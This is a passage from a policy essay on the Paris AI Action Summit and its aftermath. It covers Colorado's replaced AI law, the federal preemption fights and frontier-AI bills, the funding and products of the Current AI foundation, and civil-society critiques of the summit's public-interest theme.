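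That dependence is relevant to Markey's warning about "tech oligarchs" close to an authoritarian president. He was right that they were close. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes company heads standing behind Trump on the White House driveway while he took questions about their safety. One of them was OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who with his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025. The sums at stake had also grown. OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, Basu reports, and Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion.

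Markey's term "Muskocracy" proved less accurate. Musk and Trump fell out publicly within four months, and some of the companies that gained most in AI were not on good terms with the president. Basu describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "MAGA bogeyman". Power did concentrate, but more in a group of rival companies than in Musk.

### Colorado's law and the patchwork

The panel's disagreement about state laws was narrower than it sounds. Chilson, Jain and Zhu all accepted that states were responding to real harms, and both men gave sexual deepfakes as an example. Chilson wanted laws aimed at specific harms like these. Jain also wanted states to address systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, often without the person knowing, and he cited Colorado. Zhu worried that companies would have to study up to 50 different frameworks, and that states with little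 technical talent would duplicate each other's enforcement.

Her argument against a patchwork is the same one von der Leyen uses for the AI Act. Both wanted one set of rules for a large market. Hendrix does not draw the connection, although it complicates his picture of a transatlantic divide. The EU got its single set of rules by passing a demanding law, whereas the first American attempts would have blocked state regulation without putting much in its place.

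The Colorado law that Jain praised never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement. The law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, conceded to CBS News (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive". Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the retreat to the same fear of overregulation that motivated the EU's delay and Trump's campaign against state laws.

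Jain lost about half of what he wanted. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the requirement for annual impact assessments, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It still requires companies to disclose and document automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

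### The attempts to override the states

Hendrix left open whether the US would get one federal policy or many state ones. Within months, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the 2025 budget bill. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote it so that states would have to comply to get federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

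Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, telling the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He again threatened to withhold some of the broadband money, and he criticised Colorado's law by name. But a president cannot repeal state laws by order, so preempting them, or overriding them with federal law, still required Congress.

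By this time the most contested laws were ones the panel had not discussed. California and New York had passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage severe risks. The Carnegie Endowment had noticed in July 2025 that state bills of this kind were shifting from liability towards transparency.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act that included a three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that its preemption was so broad that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. The more modest FRONTIER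 Act followed in July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have preempted new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how people use AI.

Even that proved too much. On 16 September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for binding federal standards as a floor, with states free to go further. The three main bills of December 2026 all leave the states that freedom, although one of them, the revised FRONTIER Act, contains no binding federal safety standards. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable" that none of them would override stronger state laws. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they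 differ in how far they go:

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

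The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system for advanced models, which is much closer to what Obernolte accused the EU of building than anything in the AI Act. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan is still talking to him. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three bills.

None of these bills is law, and there is almost no time left to pass one before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. The patchwork Zhu described is therefore still in place. A federal floor would only partly remove it, because companies would have to meet both the national standard and any stricter state rules.

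## Did Paris deliver the public-interest AI that activists asked for?

Hendrix lists public-interest AI among the summit's main themes, and two short clips in the episode are most relevant to it. In one, von der Leyen welcomes "the AI foundation that is being launched today", meaning Current AI. In the other, which closes the episode, Whittaker tells Sky News what she thinks is wrong with the AI that people already have. Hendrix doesn't connect the two clips, though Current AI was the closest the summit came to answering Whittaker's criticism.

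In her clip, Whittaker complains that "a handful of companies" still control AI. She argues that an AI agent can only know what is in the data it has access to, which creates a constant temptation to build AI that invades people's privacy. She finds it "fairly absurd" that organisations with such a large role in social and economic life expect everyone to "just trust rhetoric". She would rather have "receipts", and systems that are open source, verified and democratically governed.

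Openness is easier to provide than verification or democratic governance, because a company can publish its code and still decide by itself what to build, whose data to use and whom to charge. Verification requires an outsider with enough access and skill to check the company's claims. Democratic governance would give the public some power over the people in charge, which is rare in AI projects of any kind.

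### Who put up the money?

Current AI, a nonprofit that gives grants and builds its own products, started on 11 February 2025 with $400 million and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025).

The MacArthur Foundation's launch announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists seven core partners: the French government, Google, Salesforce, the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the AI Collaborative. The last four are philanthropies, and the AI Collaborative is part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. Hugging Face, Instacart, Sakana AI and two others joined as "supporters", which Fortune took to mean they had promised less money. Eleven "champions", mostly heads of technology companies,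 signed an open letter supporting the partnership.

Nine countries joined as partners: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025) reported eleven governments, including Slovakia, apparently a mistake for Slovenia. The figure of eleven may come from the number of champions. The EU is on none of the lists, so von der Leyen's promise to "fully support" the foundation seems to have been a political endorsement without funding.

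Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, puts France's own share at €100 million, while the news site Unite.AI gives $100 million. The figure is probably in euros, because the French state budgets in euros, but this remains unsettled because French officials also used euros for Current AI's total, which the partners had announced in dollars. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, told a parliamentary committee in March 2025 that the foundation had an initial 400 million euros (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025)), and the French Foreign Ministry gave the same figure in a memo. At February 2025 exchange rates, the difference was only a few million dollars, and France's share was about a quarter of the total either way.

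More importantly, the funding committed to Current AI has barely changed. In July 2026, seventeen months after the launch, Stanciuc reported that commitments "now top $400m". Current AI had about 16% of its target after more than a quarter of its five years.

Martin Tisné, who founded Current AI, was also chief executive of the AI Collaborative, one of its main funders. As France's special envoy for public-interest AI, he helped the host government plan the summit's public-interest theme. These overlapping roles probably explain how Current AI was ready in time. But the overlap was a poor start by Whittaker's standard of democratic governance, and so was Google's presence among the core partners. Ayah Bdeir, who became Current AI's chief executive in January 2026, told TechCrunch that the backers are "not investors, they're funders". This means they get no financial return, but they can still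 have influence.

### Data, openness and accountability

At the launch, the partners set three aims for Current AI: data, openness and accountability. Current AI would widen access to valuable datasets in fields such as health, education and the media, and support open standards and tools that other people can adapt. Its accountability work would cover transparency, auditing and public engagement, including ways to measure AI's social and environmental effects.

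These stated aims are close to what Whittaker wanted. Open tools and audits match two of her demands almost word for word, and "public engagement" at least points towards the third. The data aim fits less well, because the founders wanted to expand access to "high-quality public and private datasets", with healthcare near the top of the list, while Whittaker worried most about the industry's demand for private data. A public-interest fund could handle medical records far more carefully than a company would, but it would need rules about who may use them, which calling the data open does not provide.

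Tisné seems aware of the problem. At a session in New Delhi in February 2026, he raised indigenous data sovereignty, the idea that a community's cultural data is part of its heritage and that outsiders should not treat it as free material. *Inclusive AI* (2026), Digital Watch's record of the session, shows the speakers looking for a balance between open-source development and communities' rights. They did not find a formula, and there may not be one.

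### A device, a chatbot and four grants

The New Delhi session was mainly a product launch. Current AI and Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme, showed a handheld device called Suno Sutra that runs AI models without an internet connection. Bdeir, who had run AI strategy at Mozilla, said the two teams had built it in about six weeks.

Andrew Tergis, the lead engineer, demonstrated an application for people with impaired vision. The user presses a button and asks about their surroundings in their own language, one of more than 22 that Bhashini covers. The device takes a photograph and then works through five steps:

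1. A speech-recognition model turns the question into text.
2. A translation model turns the text into English.
3. A large language model answers the question with the help of the photograph.
4. The translation model turns the answer back into the user's language.
5. A speech model reads it aloud.

In the demonstration, Tergis asked in English what was on the table. The device correctly named wrappers from three brands of chocolate bar.

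This answers Whittaker on privacy better than anything else to come out of the summit. The question, the photograph and the answer all stay on the device, so no company receives them. Anyone can also write applications for it and load other models. The organisers promised "complete privacy and control" in *Making AI for everyone*, Current AI's invitation to the event.

The project did less well on verification. Bhashini's engineers had to compress the models to fit them onto a small device, and compression usually reduces accuracy. Shalindra Pal Singh of Bhashini said that this time there was "no hit on the accuracy", but he gave no figures. Such figures are roughly what Whittaker meant by asking for receipts. The prototype also used an Nvidia processor, though Tergis said the software didn't depend on it.

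A less obvious weakness is the reliance on translation through English. The session was partly about cultural loss, and Bdeir described how her own family had drifted from Arabic to English online because the technology handled Arabic badly. One speaker told of a young woman in Jharkhand, in eastern India, who was labelling images for an AI dataset. She knew from local experience that a certain insect was good for the plants, but she was expected to label it a pest. A translation layer would not catch that mistake. A farmer could ask about the insect in her own language and get a fluent but wrong answer, because the underlying model had been trained on data from elsewhere. To fix this, Current AI would have to pay for local data and for models trained on it, which is slower and more expensive than building a device.

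Bhashini provided $110,000 for a competition in which developers build on the prototype. In July 2026 Current AI followed with a chatbot, Alpha Chat. Bdeir described the larger ambition as a "public option" for AI that would be free to everyone, like the World Wide Web.

The grants have been small so far. By that month Current AI had awarded $3.2 million to four recipients in a first round, or 0.8% of the $400 million. Spread evenly over five years, the commitments would allow $80 million a year, so the first round equals about two weeks of spending at that rate. Current AI has other expenses, and a new foundation may be right to spend slowly, particularly when its chief executive arrived eleven months after the launch. Still, anyone who heard Macron promise in the launch announcement that Current AI "can change the world of AI" would have expected more by then.

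Even the full sum is small beside the private investment in AI infrastructure that the French announced that week. Assemblée nationale records say Macron secured €109 billion for France, nearly 300 times as much. Bdeir herself argues that an alternative to the leading companies has to be ambitious enough to match their scale. By that reasoning, Current AI cannot yet compete with them, and it is more useful to judge it by whether it pays for things they neglect, such as tools for small languages.

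### Whose interest is the public interest?

Part of the trouble is that people at the summit meant different things by "public-interest AI." The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs called the theme "Public Service AI" on its English page, which sounds like software for schools and hospitals, while activists meant something closer to a transfer of power.

Five days before the summit, Bouverot described the foundation to French members of parliament in more commercial terms. She said it would support databases and open-source tools "for innovation", according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025). She also said the summit had a clear economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, and that France was betting on open source to keep up with the United States and China. Macron likewise expected Current AI to help develop "our own AI ecosystems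 in France and Europe".

On this account, the public gains because local start-ups gain. If a few firms control the technology, helping other firms compete with them spreads power, and Chappaz told the committee that AI was too important to leave to a handful of large companies. But this approach makes the public interest depend on a business strategy in which people who will never found a start-up have little say.

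Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who attended the summit as delegates, saw the same drift. They run the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies. In *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, they wrote that the meeting had been meant to interrupt the boosterism around AI, but that the "false urgency" of an arms race was about to push that purpose aside in favour of "narrow industry interests".

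A year later, Kak and three co-authors took the argument further in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026). They recall that many campaigners in Paris had asked for competition policy alongside public funding, because open public-interest AI would fail in a market that already favoured the giants. Their best evidence is India's digital payments system, which the government built as open public infrastructure. Anyone could join, but the companies with the most money and users benefited most, and Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe now dominate the system.

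The same could happen to Current AI. If it pays for a good dataset in Hindi or Yoruba and gives it away, Google can use the data too, and has far more computing power to use it with. Before the New Delhi summit, Deshmukh and colleagues asked whether its enthusiasm for linguistic diversity would produce "genuinely localized alternatives" or only help the dominant products reach more people. Suno Sutra is a fair attempt at an alternative, since users can run it without any large company's servers. But somebody would have to make and sell the device, and six weeks of work on a prototype can't show whether anyone will.

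Campaigners could at least point to the Paris statement's line against market concentration. It is hard to say whether they got it included, since European governments had their own reasons for wanting it. The signatories attached no measures to it.

### Inside the working groups

Civil society had a formal role in preparing the summit. More than 800 people from government, business, research and NGOs joined contact groups that met regularly from the summer of 2024, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs. Ten civil-society bodies had seats in the group on global governance. Bouverot said about a hundred events would take place in Paris during the week, and that more people wanted to attend the summit itself than the Grand Palais could hold.

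This was an improvement on the much smaller meeting at Bletchley Park. It gave campaigners months to make their case to officials, and gave some of them a place at the summit. It also gave French officials a basis for calling the summit "very open and inclusive", as Chappaz did in parliament afterwards. She said the aim was for decisions to involve everyone with a stake in them.

Deshmukh and colleagues are much less impressed. They describe the summits' channels for participation as "often box-checking", and note that organisers have consistently reserved the second day for closed conversations between governments and industry, with very few civil-society groups present. In Paris, the leaders spoke on the second day. Kak and Myers West made a similar complaint during the summit, writing that governments and companies were setting the terms of the AI race in private, outside the event.

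The two accounts are compatible because Chappaz was describing who could come and talk, while Kak and her colleagues were describing who decided. A group can sit on a panel for six months and never see the negotiations that produce the important announcements, such as the €109 billion. Kak was a delegate and still thought that the decisions were happening elsewhere, so the frequent complaint that organisers left civil society outside is too simple for Paris.

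### Outside the official programme

The largest joint demand came from environmental and digital-rights groups. Before the summit, the Green Screen Coalition, a network that works on climate and digital rights, coordinated a statement on AI's environmental harm, backed by more than 100 organisations. They wanted the industry to stop relying on fossil fuels, keep its computing within environmental limits and disclose its impact. They also wanted communities to have a say over the data centres built near them.

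The French government responded with the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which it launched at the summit with the UN. Chappaz said the coalition would encourage smaller models and more efficient use of resources. That overlaps with the statement, but its central demand was for limits, and the coalition sets none. The coalition's main goal, as quoted by Computer Weekly, is to keep up "momentum" for later summits and climate conferences. Chappaz also named attracting data centres as the first priority of the national AI strategy, and presented France's low-carbon nuclear electricity as an advantage. Nuclear power makes a French data centre cleaner than one that runs on gas, but it doesn't address the objection that there are too many data centres already.

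Groups worried about advanced AI held their own meetings. Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes organised AI Safety Connect to bring together officials, companies and safety researchers, and the Paris AI Security Forum covered protecting powerful models from theft and attack. These were more working meetings than protests, so looking for a list of demands may be a mistake. Neither visibly influenced the Paris statement, which contains little about severe risks.

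Other events were official but not part of the main programme. Laura Kupe, who helped host one called "Trustworthy Innovation for a Connected World", describes it in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit*. Another participant in the same collection thought governments had missed a chance to address the global inequalities that AI makes worse. Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the French foreign ministry who stressed that he spoke only for himself, had given parliament a similar warning before the summit. He said that rich companies profit from data labelled by workers in poorer countries, and that few people had discussed this side of AI.

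The bluntest discussion took place right after the summit, when the podcast Computer Says Maybe recorded its first live show in Paris, the "Paris Post-Mortem". The host, Alix Dunn, had invited four guests:

- Amba Kak of AI Now
- Abeba Birhane, who runs an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin
- Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute in Bangalore
- Nabiha Syed, executive director of the Mozilla Foundation

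They discussed what people at the summit might have meant when they "kept saying 'public interest AI' over and over". Four specialists who had worked on these questions for years still had to guess, which suggests that the organisers never settled on a definition.

The episode included no formal demands, but two of its guests, Kak and Kapoor, continued the discussion in a January 2026 essay on the New Delhi summit, written with two others. The four ask whether campaigners should take part in these meetings at all, and they see good reasons to stay away. They think that campaigners have most power in national politics and in local fights over data centres, and that a summit can distract from both. They also admit that the French theme gave people room to imagine AI that industry does not lead, even if news coverage mostly focused on Macron's "chest-thumping" about French companies. They chose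 to engage with New Delhi on their own terms, through a series of critical pieces about the summit's official themes.
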